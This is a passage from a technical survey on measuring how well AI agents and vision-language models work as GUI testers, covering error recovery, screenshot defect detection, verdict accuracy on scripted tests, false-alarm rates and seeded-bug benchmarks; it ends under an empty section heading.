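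For these reasons, *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independence as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It concludes that long runs tend to go either well or very badly. The average error rate per step is therefore a poor substitute for running whole tests and counting how many go off course.

### Recovering from a misclick

An error does no harm to the verdict if the tester notices it and repairs the damage in time. If it does so for a share r of its errors, the chance of at least one uncorrected error becomes

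1 − (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

Recovering from two-thirds of errors would reduce the 46% in the example to 18%, and the 10% to about 3%.

Wang, Wen and colleagues use a slightly richer model in which the tester is on track, off track or has failed for good. At each step, a tester that is on track has a 3% chance of going off track, and one that is off track has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, the tester has about a 10% chance of avoiding permanent failure for 100 steps. If an off-track tester also has a 25% chance per step of getting back on track, this rises to about 60%. By the same equations, recovery raises the chance of finishing a 20-step test on track from 54% to 84%. These rates are illustrative, but they show that better recovery can help greatly even if the tester clicks no more accurately.

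Computer-use agents often fail to complete a task after a wrong click. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected real mistakes by 12 agents, replayed each one and had another agent take over. The agents that took over completed the task in 43.1% of cases after a click on the wrong element, and in 35.2% after a click that missed its intended target. These rates also reflect how hard the tasks were.

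Delay made recovery harder. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of tasks when it took over right after the mistake, but 33.5% when it took over five steps later. Qwen3-VL-Plus recognised that something had gone wrong in 65.4% of cases, compared with 33.9% for GPT-5.1 and 5.9% for GUI-Owl-7B.

Misclicks should be among the easier errors to notice, because the screen usually shows the wrong result at once. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) contrasts them with wrong decisions in workflows of more than 60 steps, which stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps. A mistaken click on "Save as template" falls between the two, because the application responds immediately but with a message that looks like success. The tester may not discover the problem until it reloads the page.

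Even when evidence of an error is visible, agents often don't act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run ended, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These were mostly research and question-answering tasks, so the rates may differ for GUI testing. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) studied computer-use agents directly and found that they lacked the tendency and the ability to recover on their own.

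Retrying a failed click can correct a misclick, but it can also hide a bug. If "Save" fails on the first click and works on the second, a tester that silently retries will pass the test and miss an intermittent defect. A misclick can also change the result of a later test, for example by creating an unwanted template. It is safer to restore the application to its starting state, repeat the test and keep both attempts in the record. If the failure recurs and the marked click is on the correct button both times, the fault is more likely to be in the application.

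## Measuring how well models spot visual defects in screenshots

A model may fail to report a half-covered "Save" button because it overlooked the defect or because it never reached the page. To separate these causes, evaluators can give the model one existing screenshot, or a short series of them, and ask whether anything looks wrong and where. The model does not click anything, so wrong-widget errors and badly timed screenshots cannot affect the score. This division comes from Zhao and colleagues' *GUI Testing Arena*, which scores defect detection separately from planning a test and carrying it out.

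Most of the defects visible in a screenshot belong to the two classes of display defect, since a broken button can look the same as a working one. "Measuring bug reports from open-ended exploration" covers agents that must find display defects on their own, and "Measuring pass and fail verdicts on scripted tests" covers verdicts on whole tests.

### Why the test set needs correct screens

Suppose one model reports a defect on every screen. Another flags 80% of defective screens and 10% of correct ones. With these invented rates, the scores depend heavily on the test set:

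| Test set | Flags everything: precision | Flags everything: F1 | Selective model: precision | Selective model: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 defective screens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| 100 defective, 100 correct | 50% | 67% | 89% | 84% |
| 100 defective, 1,900 correct | 5% | 10% | 30% | 43% |

The useless model scores highest on the first set. Adding an equal number of correct screens reveals its weakness, but its F1 is still 67%, so any F1 near that level on a balanced set is suspect. The last row is closest to everyday testing, where most screens are fine.

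A model that flags almost every image can get a higher F1 than one that rarely flags clean images. In *VideoGameQA-Bench*, Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 video game images, half of them with visual glitches. Gemma-3 gave valid answers for 460 images with glitches and 453 without, and it flagged all 460 of the former and 446 of the latter. Its F1 was 67.3%, slightly higher than the 65.8% of o3, which flagged only 3.2% of the clean images.

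### Display defects in commercial apps

Popular apps seldom have visible display defects, so real examples are hard to collect. *UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2026) therefore combines real defects with ones that designers made by hand. Its Chinese test set has 4,759 pages from 11 apps. The supplement lists 21 devices, including tablets and a foldable phone, and some pages use dark mode or large text.

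The designers worked in Figma, a design program. To create a wrongly shortened label, for example, they covered part of the text with a rectangle in the background colour and put an ellipsis on top in a matching font. They avoided automated scripts, which might leave unnatural traces in the image. According to a summary of *UI-Lens* on the website Paper Notes, the models' average accuracy was 62.8% on the synthetic examples and 61.8% on the real ones, so the synthetic examples do not seem to have been much easier.

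For five of the six defect types, the model sees one screen and says whether it has that type of defect. The prompt defines the defect and lists things not to report. Half the screens for each type have no defect. The prompt also asks for a rough location, such as "top left", but this doesn't count toward the score, so a model can get credit for flagging the wrong element on a defective page. The *Dataset Card for UI-Lens* lists a bounding box for each of these defects, so other researchers could score location too.

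The sixth type, text inconsistency, needs a sequence of screens, such as the steps of a purchase. The model lists every contradiction it finds. A reported contradiction counts as correct if it involves at least one of the same pages as a recorded defect and describes the same problem.

The F1 scores below, from the Paper Notes summary, cover three of the models and the average of all nine:

| Defect | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seed1.6-Vision | GPT-5 | Average of nine |
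|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text overflows its container | 64.7% | 52.5% | 6.8% | 22.2% |
| Content is cut off | 61.6% | 62.3% | 25.5% | 42.1% |
| Containers overlap | 65.1% | 63.2% | 34.7% | 33.8% |
| Content is missing | 67.7% | 69.3% | 60.2% | 57.8% |
| Text has a needless ellipsis | 75.0% | 77.3% | 81.1% | 75.2% |
| Text is inconsistent across screens | 24.9% | 7.6% | 19.4% | 11.4% |

The paper's abstract counts ten models and gives slightly lower averages for overflow (20.4%), overlap (31.2%) and inconsistency (10.6%).

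On the first three defect types, which depend on the exact edges of elements, none of these three models reached the F1 of 67% that a model would get by flagging every screen. Average accuracy on those types was between 50% and 54%, about the same as guessing. Gemini found 81% of defects with a precision of 57%, which on a balanced set means that it also flagged roughly 62% of the correct screens. GPT-5, by contrast, rarely reported overflow, and its F1 implies that it missed more than nine in ten cases.

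Changing the prompt hardly helped. Adding one worked example raised F1 by 0.6 points for Gemini and 2.5 for Seed1.6-Vision. Asking the models to check their own answers raised Gemini's F1 by 0.1 points and lowered Seed1.6-Vision's by 1.0.

The inconsistency scores partly reflect strict labels. The annotation rules count "500 g" on one page and "0.5 kg" on another as a defect. They also count "valid only Monday to Friday" paired with "unavailable Saturday, Sunday". A model that doesn't flag these differences may still have read both pages correctly. Missing a price difference, such as a product listed at 58.9 on one page and 51.6 on another, is a much more serious failure.

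### Newer models and the location of a defect

The models in *UI-Lens* date from 2024 and 2025. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *ScreenProof* on 2,765 phone screens, of which 607 were clean and the rest had one labelled fault each. They created the faults by changing the page's code, so they knew which element was wrong. Some faults, such as overlapping elements, would be wrong in any design, while others break the style of the page, such as one square button among round ones.

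A finding counts only if the model draws a box that closely matches the faulty element. The measure is intersection over union:

IoU = area shared by the two boxes / total area that they cover.

The IoU has to be at least 0.5. Suppose "Save" measures 100 by 40 pixels. A box of 120 by 50 pixels around it has an IoU of 0.67 and passes. A 600 by 400 pixel box around the whole form has an IoU of 0.02 and fails.

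| Model | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated screens flagged | General faults found | Style faults found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0.37 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% | 0.31 |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 62% | 0.48 |

Claude Opus 5.5 found the most faults of the three commercial models, but it also flagged most of the clean screens. ProofJudge, a small open model that Sun and colleagues trained for this task, needs a confidence threshold to keep its false alarms low. Without the threshold, it flagged 25% of the real clean screens and 58% of the generated ones. It also had the advantage of training on faults from the same generator as the test faults. On OwlEye, an older set of real Android screenshots on which models only had to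 say whether a screen was faulty, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest F1, at 0.86 compared with 0.72 for ProofJudge, but it flagged 28% of the normal screens.

### Video games as a harder case

Games are harder to judge because they have no standard appearance, and a floating car may be a glitch or part of the story. Taesiri and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on several tasks, four of which resemble GUI testing:

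| Task | What the model has to do | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Visual unit test | Check details of a scene, such as whether a door is open | 53.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| UI unit test | Read menus, charts, maps and progress bars | 40.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Visual regression test | Compare a scene with a reference image and ignore permitted changes | 45.2% (o4-mini) |
| Glitch detection | Decide whether a single image contains a glitch | 82.8% (GPT-4o) |

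The regression scores are easy to misread. Each answer is pass or fail, so random guessing would score about 50%, yet every model scored lower, and one scored 12%. Probably most of the pairs should fail and the models passed them. Taesiri and colleagues built the pairs from scenes with objects removed and from cutscenes with glitches, and they mention no pairs that should pass. If there are few or none, a model that rejected every pair would score close to 100%.

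The glitch test includes clean images, so it also measures false alarm rates. GPT-4o found 83.6% of the glitches and flagged 17.8% of the clean images. Gemini 2.5 Pro found about as many glitches but flagged 32.8% of the clean images. Taesiri and colleagues calculated that if only 5% of images had glitches, GPT-4o's precision would fall from 82.4% to 19.8%, or about four false alarms for each glitch it correctly flagged.

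Results from a studio's own testing videos also suggest caution. In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) took 19,738 frames from 41 hours of gameplay. With a single prompt, their model was 72% accurate, but its precision was only 50%.

### Choosing a reference

A tester can judge a screen by itself or compare it with something:

| Reference | What it can reveal on the settings page | Main weakness |
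|---|---|---|
| None | "Save" runs off the screen | A cleanly deleted button leaves nothing to notice |
| Written requirement | "Save" is grey, but the requirement says blue | It covers only what someone wrote down |
| Earlier screenshot | "Save" was there last week and is now gone | Intended changes look like defects, and old defects look normal |
| Design mock-up | "Save" is on the wrong side of "Save as template" | Someone has to keep the mock-up current |

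Without a reference for comparison, a model can judge a screenshot only against general expectations of how interfaces should look. *Minuku Detecting Diverse Display Issues in Mobile Apps with Small scale Dataset* (2025) describes display issues as violations of people's common-sense expectations of an interface. Those expectations are enough to identify overlapping text, but not a violation of a rule specific to one product.

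A written requirement should state the rule itself. When Sun and colleagues only named the design language that a page should follow, the commercial models flagged 54% to 89% of clean pages. Models correctly answered 91% to 99% of questions about Google's well-documented Material 3 Expressive, but only 14% to 32% of those about MagicOS 11. With a rule such as "buttons have a corner radius of 28 pixels" in the prompt, the model doesn't need to know the design language, although it still has to see when a button breaks the rule.

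In *RefGlitch-Bench*, Yu, Wiens and colleagues (2026) measured how showing a model an earlier, clean frame affects its ability to spot glitches. They recorded a game with glitches that they could switch on and off, then paired 1,000 test frames with clean frames from the same videos. Half of the test frames had a glitch. Adding the paired frame raised GPT-5's recall from 34% to 64% and barely changed its precision, which fell from 88% to 87%. Gemini 3 Flash's recall rose from 61% to 98%, but its precision fell from 70% to 58%. The share of clean test frames it wrongly flagged therefore rose from about 26% to 71%, probably because it treated harmless differences between the paired frames as glitches.

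The reference image has to show the right scene and be free of glitches. With an unrelated image, Qwen3-VL-8B's recall fell from 28% to 11%. Yu and colleagues tried choosing the reference automatically, using the latest frame the model had judged free of glitches, but on real gameplay a third of the selected frames contained a glitch. The model wrongly flagged 58% of clean frames when the reference was clean and 84% when it was faulty, though the second figure comes from only 37 frames. For GUI testing, this suggests using screenshots that a person has approved rather than those from the last passing run.

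### Comparing a screen with its mock-up

Designers often draw an app's screens before anyone builds them. Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *GUIPilot*, use these mock-ups as the oracle and look for places where the finished app differs:

1. A detection model finds the widgets in the mock-up and the screenshot, and records the position, size and type of each. Text recognition reads their labels.
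2. The program sorts both sets of widgets from top to bottom, and from left to right within a row.
3. It gives each possible pair a similarity score:

   similarity = position × area × shape × type,

   where each factor measures how alike the two widgets are in that respect.
4. It picks the set of pairs with the highest total similarity that keeps both lists in order. A mock-up widget without a partner is missing from the app, and an app widget without a partner is extra.
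5. It compares the type, text and colour of each pair and reports differences above a threshold.

Matching whole lists prevents one missing widget from causing mismatches among the rest. An earlier tool, GVT, matched widgets by relative position. When the last row of one screen was missing, it paired "Cancel" with "Create".

Liu and colleagues tested *GUIPilot* on 80 apps and 160 mock-ups. For detecting differences between screens, the abstract gives a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 98.6%, but the introduction gives 94.5% and 99.6%. Both pairs are far higher than the scores of models that judge screens without a reference, though the tasks and data differ. The tool also found nine inconsistencies in a trading app with 32 million users, and the app's experts confirmed all nine.

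*GUIPilot* uses a vision-language model only to work out the actions that lead from one screen to the next. The matching program compares the images, so these figures are not evidence that vision-language models do this well. A team with reliable mock-ups may therefore not need a vision-language model for this check, but it would need to exclude names, prices and other live data, which will differ from the mock-up's sample text.

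### Choosing and labelling the screens

Correct screens should include designs that look wrong but are not. The *UI-Lens* rules are a good starting list: items cut off at the edge of a scrolling list, text that fades out, default avatars, and areas left empty until the user uploads something. The list should also include a "Save" button on the settings page that stays grey until the user changes a setting.

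Sun and colleagues made such cases systematically. For one type of fault, they widened the letter spacing of a single label. For the matching correct page, they widened it on every similar label, which kept the page consistent. Gemini 4 Argon wrongly flagged 56% of the correct pages with consistent changes like this, gpt-6.1-sol 68% and Claude Opus 5.5 96%. The rates on ordinary clean pages in the same test were 32%, 49% and 80%, so using only ordinary clean pages would have understated how often all three models raise false alarms.

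The set should also vary the window size. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* that split-screen and foldable modes increased text truncation by 184% compared with full-screen use across 50 Android apps.

People need to check the labels even when a program inserted the defects. Sun and colleagues reviewed 481 of their items by hand and found 85 mislabelled, either because a "clean" page had a fault or because the inserted change was hidden or looked fine. Removing those items changed no model's F1 by more than 0.01, but in a smaller set, errors at that rate could change which model scores highest.

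The more correct screens a test includes, the lower the false alarm rate it can confirm. If a model flags none of n correct screens, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false alarm rate is about 3/n. Taesiri and colleagues suggest a limit of 0.5% for unattended use. Confirming that a model meets this limit takes about 600 correct screens with no false alarms.

Finally, the score should cover a defect's location as well as its presence. In the game benchmark, GPT-4.1 reported a glitch in 72 of 100 videos that each contained one, but placed it within five seconds of the right moment in only 19. A wrong location can also hinder later repairs. When Sun and colleagues gave gpt-6.1-sol the code of pages that each had one style fault, it repaired 95% of the faults without hints. When it was also given Gemini 4 Argon's findings and told to fix only the real problems among them, it repaired 55%,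 because some findings pointed to the wrong element.

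## Measuring pass and fail verdicts on scripted tests

A model that judges single screenshots well can still give the wrong verdict on a whole test, because it must also carry out the steps that lead to each screen. In a scripted test, a person has already written those steps and the expected results, so every test has a right answer and evaluators can measure both sensitivity and specificity.

### Verdicts on 113 written tests

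Chevrot and colleagues asked four professional testers to write tests for a classified-ads site, a discussion forum and a shop. The testers wrote 62 tests that should pass. The researchers then created 51 tests that should fail by rewriting the text of existing tests so that a step referred to something that did not exist. They did not change the applications. One of these tests includes a step to click "Cancel" on a comment form that has no such button.

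They ran the tests with two testers of their own. SeeAct-ATA puts the whole job into a single prompt. PinATA divides it among an orchestrator that keeps track of the steps, an actor that performs them and an assertor that judges the screenshots. The scores are averages over the three applications:

| Tester and model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct-ATA, GPT-4o | 48% | 59% | 55% | 40% |
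| PinATA, GPT-4o | 88% | 57% | 71% | 61% |
| PinATA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 47% | 69% | 58% |
| PinATA, Gemini 2.0 Pro | 85% | 56% | 70% | 62% |

SeeAct-ATA's verdicts were little better than random guessing. PinATA correctly failed most of the tests that should fail, but it also failed about half of those that should pass.

The way the researchers made the failing tests probably inflates the sensitivity figures. If a step refers to a button that does not exist, a tester that is bad at finding buttons will report a failure and be scored as correct. The benchmark also provides little evidence about how well testers detect subtler defects, such as a wrong total or a setting that is lost after a reload.

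PinATA disagreed with the human testers on 26 tests whichever model it used. In 17 of them, it had trouble seeing or operating the browser. For example, it could not open a second tab, and its screenshots left out pop-up windows. In one test it typed a whole town name at once, so the list of suggestions it was supposed to choose from never appeared. A better harness could fix many of these errors without a better model. In four other tests PinATA failed to check an expected result properly, and in five it took unnecessary actions that derailed the test.

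All three models are now old. Later studies have used newer models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but with different applications and harnesses, so they don't show how PinATA would perform on the same 113 tests with a current model.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The last column of the table is the stricter measure. Suppose the missing "Cancel" button is in step 7. A tester that gives up at step 3 because it cannot operate a menu will fail the test, and so will one that overlooks the missing button and stumbles at step 8. To separate such cases from real detections, Chevrot and colleagues also recorded the step at which each test failed, and calculated

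true accuracy = (correct passes + failures at the right step) / all tests.

The mismatch rate is the share of correct failing verdicts that came at the wrong step. The reported rate for PinATA is 10% to 12%, but the paper's accuracy figures imply a higher one. With GPT-4o, the gap between accuracy and true accuracy is about 12 tests, or roughly a quarter of the approximately 46 tests that PinATA rightly failed. The same calculation gives 27% with Claude, 19% with Gemini and over 60% for SeeAct-ATA. A developer who relied on the step PinATA reported would therefore have looked at the wrong one in about one out of four or five genuine failures.

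True accuracy corrects only failing verdicts. A passing test always ends at its last step, so the stopping point doesn't show whether the tester clicked the wrong button and passed by luck. To find such passes, someone has to check the individual clicks.

### Soundness and consistency

In testing theory, a test is unsound if it can reject correct software. Salva and Taguelmimt point out that every plain-language test a model executes is therefore unsound, since the model could misread a step or a page on any run. They propose a more forgiving standard, calling a test weakly unsound if it rejects correct software only in rare circumstances.

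They set a reliability requirement for their agents using Six Sigma, a system of quality levels used in industry. Each of the three agents must exceed the three-sigma level, a success rate of 93.32%, which they describe as the minimum acceptable in many industries. One agent navigates, one checks that the page is ready for the next action, and one evaluates the expected results, or assertions. This requirement is low for a long test, because ten actions in a row would all succeed only about half the time at this rate, compared with 94% of the time at four sigma (99.38%).

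They also estimate how much a test's outcome will vary between runs. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of its results is

σ = √(p(1 − p)),

and its consistency score is 1 − 2σ. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Fixed rules can handle simple checks, such as whether a "Save" button is on the page, and these score 1. For a navigation action, the score is multiplied by that of the readiness check. The consistency of the whole test is the mean over its actions and assertions.

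Take a short test of the settings page: choose Lisbon, click "Save", and check for the notice "Settings saved". With the model Llama 3.1 70B, σ was 0.038 for navigation and 0.132 for assertions, so the scores are 0.924 and 0.736. If fixed rules confirm that the page is ready and the model judges the notice, the test's consistency is

(0.924 + 0.924 + 0.736) / 3 = 0.86.

If a fixed rule also checks the notice, the figure rises to 0.95. Writing expected results so that a rule can check them therefore makes the outcome steadier, whichever model is used.

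An agent can score high and still give wrong verdicts, because the score reflects how predictable the agent is. One that succeeds 2% of the time has the same score as one that succeeds 98% of the time. Salva and Taguelmimt saw this with Qwen3 14B, which failed some tests as regularly as it passed others. The score is also a mean, so it does not fall as a test gets longer, even though a longer test has more chances to go wrong. In their experiments, the estimate was off by an average of 2% for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 14B, but by 30% for Mistral Nemo 12B.

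The experiments covered eight models that can run on a local server: Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo 12B, Qwen3 14B, DeepSeek-R1 14B, Devstral 24B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model ran 16 full tests and 29 single assertions 20 times. Only Llama exceeded three sigma on all three tasks, with mean accuracies of at least 98%. DeepSeek-R1 judged assertions fairly well but could not navigate at all.

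Good results also depended on unambiguous wording. When models were told to assert that the term "Course" is present four times, some checked for exactly four occurrences and others for at least four. The same model sometimes changed its interpretation between runs.

These results are weak evidence about testers that read the screen, because the agents that checked readiness and judged assertions received a text list of the page's elements instead of screenshots. The list gave each element's identifier, description and type. The websites also had no intentional defects. Some assertions were deliberately false, so the models had to reject wrong statements about working pages. False assertions are easier to set up than real defects, but they may also be easier to judge correctly.

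Unnoticed navigation errors also distort the scores for judging assertions, because the assertion agent may be checking the wrong page. In a follow-up paper, *Specializing LLM Agents for Natural Language GUI Test Execution*, Bardet, Zermache and colleagues (2026) had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, perform every action in parallel from the same starting page. If the two results differed, the test continued from the larger model's page. This check changed measured abilities by up to 44%. The larger model can also make mistakes, but a change of this size is a good reason to score navigation and judgement separately.

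### Turning expected results into assertions

A model that judges a page in free text may answer differently each time. Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WebTestPilot*, showed five models the same screenshot of a shopping cart and asked each one ten times whether it contained only one item. They got seven distinct answers. Their tester, WebTestPilot, therefore converts each expected result into an assertion that ordinary code can evaluate:

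1. It splits the written requirement into steps, each with a condition, an action and an expected result.
2. It works out what the text implies. If a product should now be in the cart, then the earlier items should still be there and the subtotal should have risen by the right amount.
3. It defines symbols, which are data structures with fixed fields. A "Product" has a title, a price and a quantity, and a "Cart" has a list of products.
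4. It writes assertions about these symbols in an extended form of Python, for example that the new subtotal equals the old one plus the price of the added product.
5. During the test, it fills the symbols with values from the current page and from earlier ones. The code then checks whether the assertion holds.

To compare the cart before and after, WebTestPilot has to recognise when two screens show the same page. It finds the earlier page with the most similar DOM, and a model then decides from the screenshots whether the two pages match. On the settings page, the symbol could hold all the user's settings. The assertion would require the time zone to be Lisbon after the reload and every other setting to be unchanged. This would catch a click on "Save as template", but it would not show whether the tester or the application was at fault.

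The code compares the values exactly. But a model still has to read those values and write the assertion, and the model can get either wrong.

Teoh and colleagues tested the method on four open-source applications for documentation, events, invoicing and online shopping. They wrote 100 requirements and inserted one bug for each, modelled on real bug reports. Each bug was a missing element, inconsistent data, an action with no effect or a link to the wrong page.

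| Tester | Precision | Recall | Tests completed in a separate navigation trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebTestPilot | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| PinATA | 26% | 69% | 8% |

The last column suggests that much of PinATA's disadvantage came from navigation errors, so the table overstates how much the assertions alone contribute. WebTestPilot also caught 22 of the 23 real bugs that the researchers reproduced from public reports, while PinATA caught 15.

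The method assumes that the written requirement gives all the conditions, actions and expected results, in order. When the researchers removed a tenth of the sentences, the share of tests that WebTestPilot completed with GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 70%. Shortening the text or rewriting it in another style also lowered the share to 70%, while typing errors and filler words lowered it only to 93%. Teoh and colleagues argue that parsers built for a particular kind of document could overcome differences in style. Until a team has such a parser, it is safer to write every test in the same explicit format.

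Judging whether a test passes is much harder without written expectations. In *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten models received only the instruction used to generate each web application and had to write their own checklist before testing it. The best model, GPT-5.1, had an F1 of 26%.

### Precision when few tests should fail

WebTestPilot's 96% precision comes from a benchmark in which every test had a bug. In a regression suite that a team runs every night, nearly all of the tests should pass. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 tests should fail, and that the tester has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

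| Tester's verdict | 20 tests that should fail | 980 tests that should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 18 | 49 |
| Pass | 2 | 931 |

Of the 67 failing verdicts, 18 are right, so precision is 27%. In general, if b is the share of tests that should fail,

precision = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)).

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, because precision would still be only 29%. Raising the specificity would help far more. Half of the alarms would be right at a specificity of 98.2%, and nine in ten at 99.8%.

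PinATA with GPT-4o had a precision of about 64% on its own benchmark, where 45% of the tests should fail. By the same formula, its precision would drop to 4% in a suite where 2% of the tests should fail, if its sensitivity and specificity didn't change. WebTestPilot raised about four false alarms in its 100 tests. At that rate on working software, it would produce about 39 false alarms and 19 true ones in the larger suite, a precision of 33%. This estimate is rough because the study included no tests without a bug.

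Running each failed test again can filter out random false alarms, but a tester that cannot operate a certain menu will fail at the same point every time. If all 49 false alarms were random, only two or three would recur and precision would rise to 87%, though the tester would miss about two more bugs.

### Industrial trials

Published false-alarm rates from industrial use are scarce. Among the studies discussed here, only *ARIA* (Azevedo, Lima and Faria, 2026) gives a count of false alarms, and it comes from a trial of 30 scenarios, not routine testing. Companies may have reported other figures outside the research literature.

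ARIA tests the touchscreen system of a car. It ran on a physical test bench with a carmaker's Android-based software, and each scenario was one sentence giving a route through the menus, an action and an expected outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran every scenario first. If it reported a bug or stopped with an error, the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 ran the scenario again. The system reached a verdict in 28 scenarios:

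| Final verdict | System faulty | System working |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | 5 | 8 |
| OK | 0 | 15 |

ARIA flagged 35% of the working scenarios as faulty, and its precision was 38%. If only 2% of the scenarios had been faulty, the same rates would give a precision of about 6%. Because the sample is small, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 19% to 55%, and sensitivity could be as low as 55% even though ARIA found all five faults. Three of the five faults were also easy to anticipate because they came from a climate control system that the researchers had deliberately disabled.

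Half of the false alarms occurred because the models navigated the menus incorrectly or misread the screen. The rest came from limits of the harness, such as its inability to perform some gestures or capture messages that disappeared before the next screenshot.

False alarms fell from ten to eight in the second run, a smaller drop than would be expected if the errors were random, although ARIA also reached a verdict in six more scenarios. A simpler version, in which one agent did everything, went from 18 false alarms to eight. That agent often reported its own navigation mistakes as faults in the car's software, which is an attribution error.

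Azevedo and colleagues credit ARIA's division of work among four agents for its lower false-alarm rate on the first run. ARIA raised false alarms in 10 of 19 working scenarios, compared with 18 of 25 for the single agent. But ARIA's figure leaves out six scenarios in which it stopped with an error. They argue that this makes the comparison conservative, because those scenarios were the most likely to become false alarms. Leaving them out favors ARIA instead, because its rate then covers only the easier scenarios. If all six had become false alarms, its rate would have been 64%, not far below the single agent's 72%. Stopping with an error is still useful, because a reviewer can see at once that the tester did not finish.

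The researchers ran ARIA on six scenarios five times each, and it reached the right verdict in 24 of the 30 runs. It reported the one known defect every time. In another scenario, a Wi-Fi setting deep in the menus worked correctly, but ARIA returned one pass, two bug reports and two errors.

Volvo has a model-driven tester in production for the same kind of system. *Build or Adopt?* (Khoee, Fu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates it and two general-purpose harnesses on 66 tasks taken from the company's test cases. Every combination of harness and model completed between 55% and 61% of its runs. These figures measure task success, not verdict accuracy, so they give no false-alarm rate. The researchers also asked five testers in interviews to rate false positives and false negatives, but used the ratings only to prompt discussion and did not publish them.

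The interviews show that changing the model can change verdicts even when the software stays the same. After one model update, the tester began to misjudge whether media was playing and marked tests as failed that had passed before. After another, it kept trying to finish its task when the application had crashed, instead of reporting the crash. A team should therefore rerun tests with known answers after every model update.

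China Mobile used WebTestPilot on a warehouse management system that was still in development. The tool ran 56 tests in about 33 minutes and found eight bugs, five of which involved missing or inconsistent data. Teoh and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it raised.

### Missed bugs and the cost of review

Chevrot and colleagues prioritize sensitivity over specificity, because a failing test should not go unnoticed, while a person can review a false alarm. This seems reasonable, since reviewers look at failures and rarely at passes, so a bug the tester misses may reach users.

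This argument holds only if people keep reviewing failures carefully. In the example above, they must investigate 67 failures after each run to find 18 real ones. At ten minutes each, that takes about 11 hours, and a nightly suite produces a new batch the next day. Reviewers who find that almost three out of four alarms are false may start to dismiss them quickly. If they do, the team can no longer use the tester's sensitivity to estimate how many bugs it will catch.

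Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second tester has a sensitivity of only 70% but a specificity of 99%:

| | Sensitive tester | Cautious tester |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 18 | 14 |
| False alarms | 49 | 10 |
| Bugs caught if people review every alarm properly | 18 | 14 |
| Bugs caught if people wrongly dismiss a third of the sensitive tester's true alarms | 12 | 14 |

With careful review, the sensitive tester catches four more bugs but also raises 39 more false alarms, or about ten wasted reviews for each extra bug. That is worthwhile for a payment system but probably not for a page of cosmetic settings. The sensitive tester loses its advantage if reviewers dismiss a third of its true alarms.

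None of the studies discussed here measured whether reviewers of GUI tests stop checking reported failures. The nearest evidence is from Volvo, where testers told Khoee and colleagues that they still check failures against screenshots, logs and the record of the agent's actions, and sometimes repeat the whole test by hand. This shows that review takes effort, but not that its quality declines. A team can measure this by adding failures with known causes to the review queue and counting how many of the genuine ones reviewers dismiss.

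## Measuring bug reports from open-ended exploration

A scripted test ends in one verdict, which is either right or wrong, but a tester that explores on its own returns a list of bug reports. Nobody has a complete list of the application's bugs to check these reports against, so evaluators use applications with some known bugs and measure how many of those the tester finds.

GUITAR-Bench (Wang et al., 2026) lets the tester explore web apps with seeded defects. GUITestScape, another benchmark (Chen et al., 2026), instead gives the tester navigation tasks in Android apps with defects that users or developers had already reported.

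### Seeding and replay in GUITAR-Bench

Seeding can go wrong without anyone noticing. If an edit to the code has no visible effect, every tester will appear to have missed a bug. Wang and colleagues guard against this by running each defect before they accept it:

1. **Collect real fixes.** They searched 22 open-source projects for bug fixes that affect the interface. For interaction bugs, they looked for fixes that came with a test operating the GUI. For display bugs, they relied on messages that mention layout, rendering or styling. This gave 3,595 fixes.
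2. **Extract patterns.** A language model condensed a sample of the fixes into 26 general patterns, such as a button that has lost the code that should run when someone clicks it.
3. **Insert a defect.** In a new application, a model finds code that fits a pattern and makes a small edit. It also writes down the correct behaviour, the expected symptom and a short script of clicks and typing that should reproduce it.
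4. **Replay.** A program starts a clean build and a defective build from the same data and runs the script on both. A vision-language model compares the screenshots, and the defect stays only if the symptom appears in the defective build alone.
5. **Combine.** All the defects for one application go into a single build. The program replays every script again and drops any defect that another one hides or blocks.

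An edit that introduces a bug might stop "Save" on the settings page from storing the time zone, while the page still shows "Settings saved". The original and defective builds then look identical right after the click. When the replay program leaves the page, comes back and reloads it, only the defective build shows the old time zone.

Two people then tried each of the 103 surviving defects by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and 95 passed. Replay shows that a defect is visible, but not that it resembles the bugs users encounter. A model wrote every edit, although the patterns come from real fixes and each defect class makes up roughly the same share of the defects as it does of those fixes.

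Ten of the 20 web apps are open-source projects, and the other ten are AI-generated copies of commercial products such as Gmail and Notion. The copies contain 21 of the 23 defects that lie at least three actions from the entry page. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found these deep defects about as often as the shallower ones (73.9% against 72.2%), but the comparison is largely between AI-generated and human-written apps.

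### What the agents found

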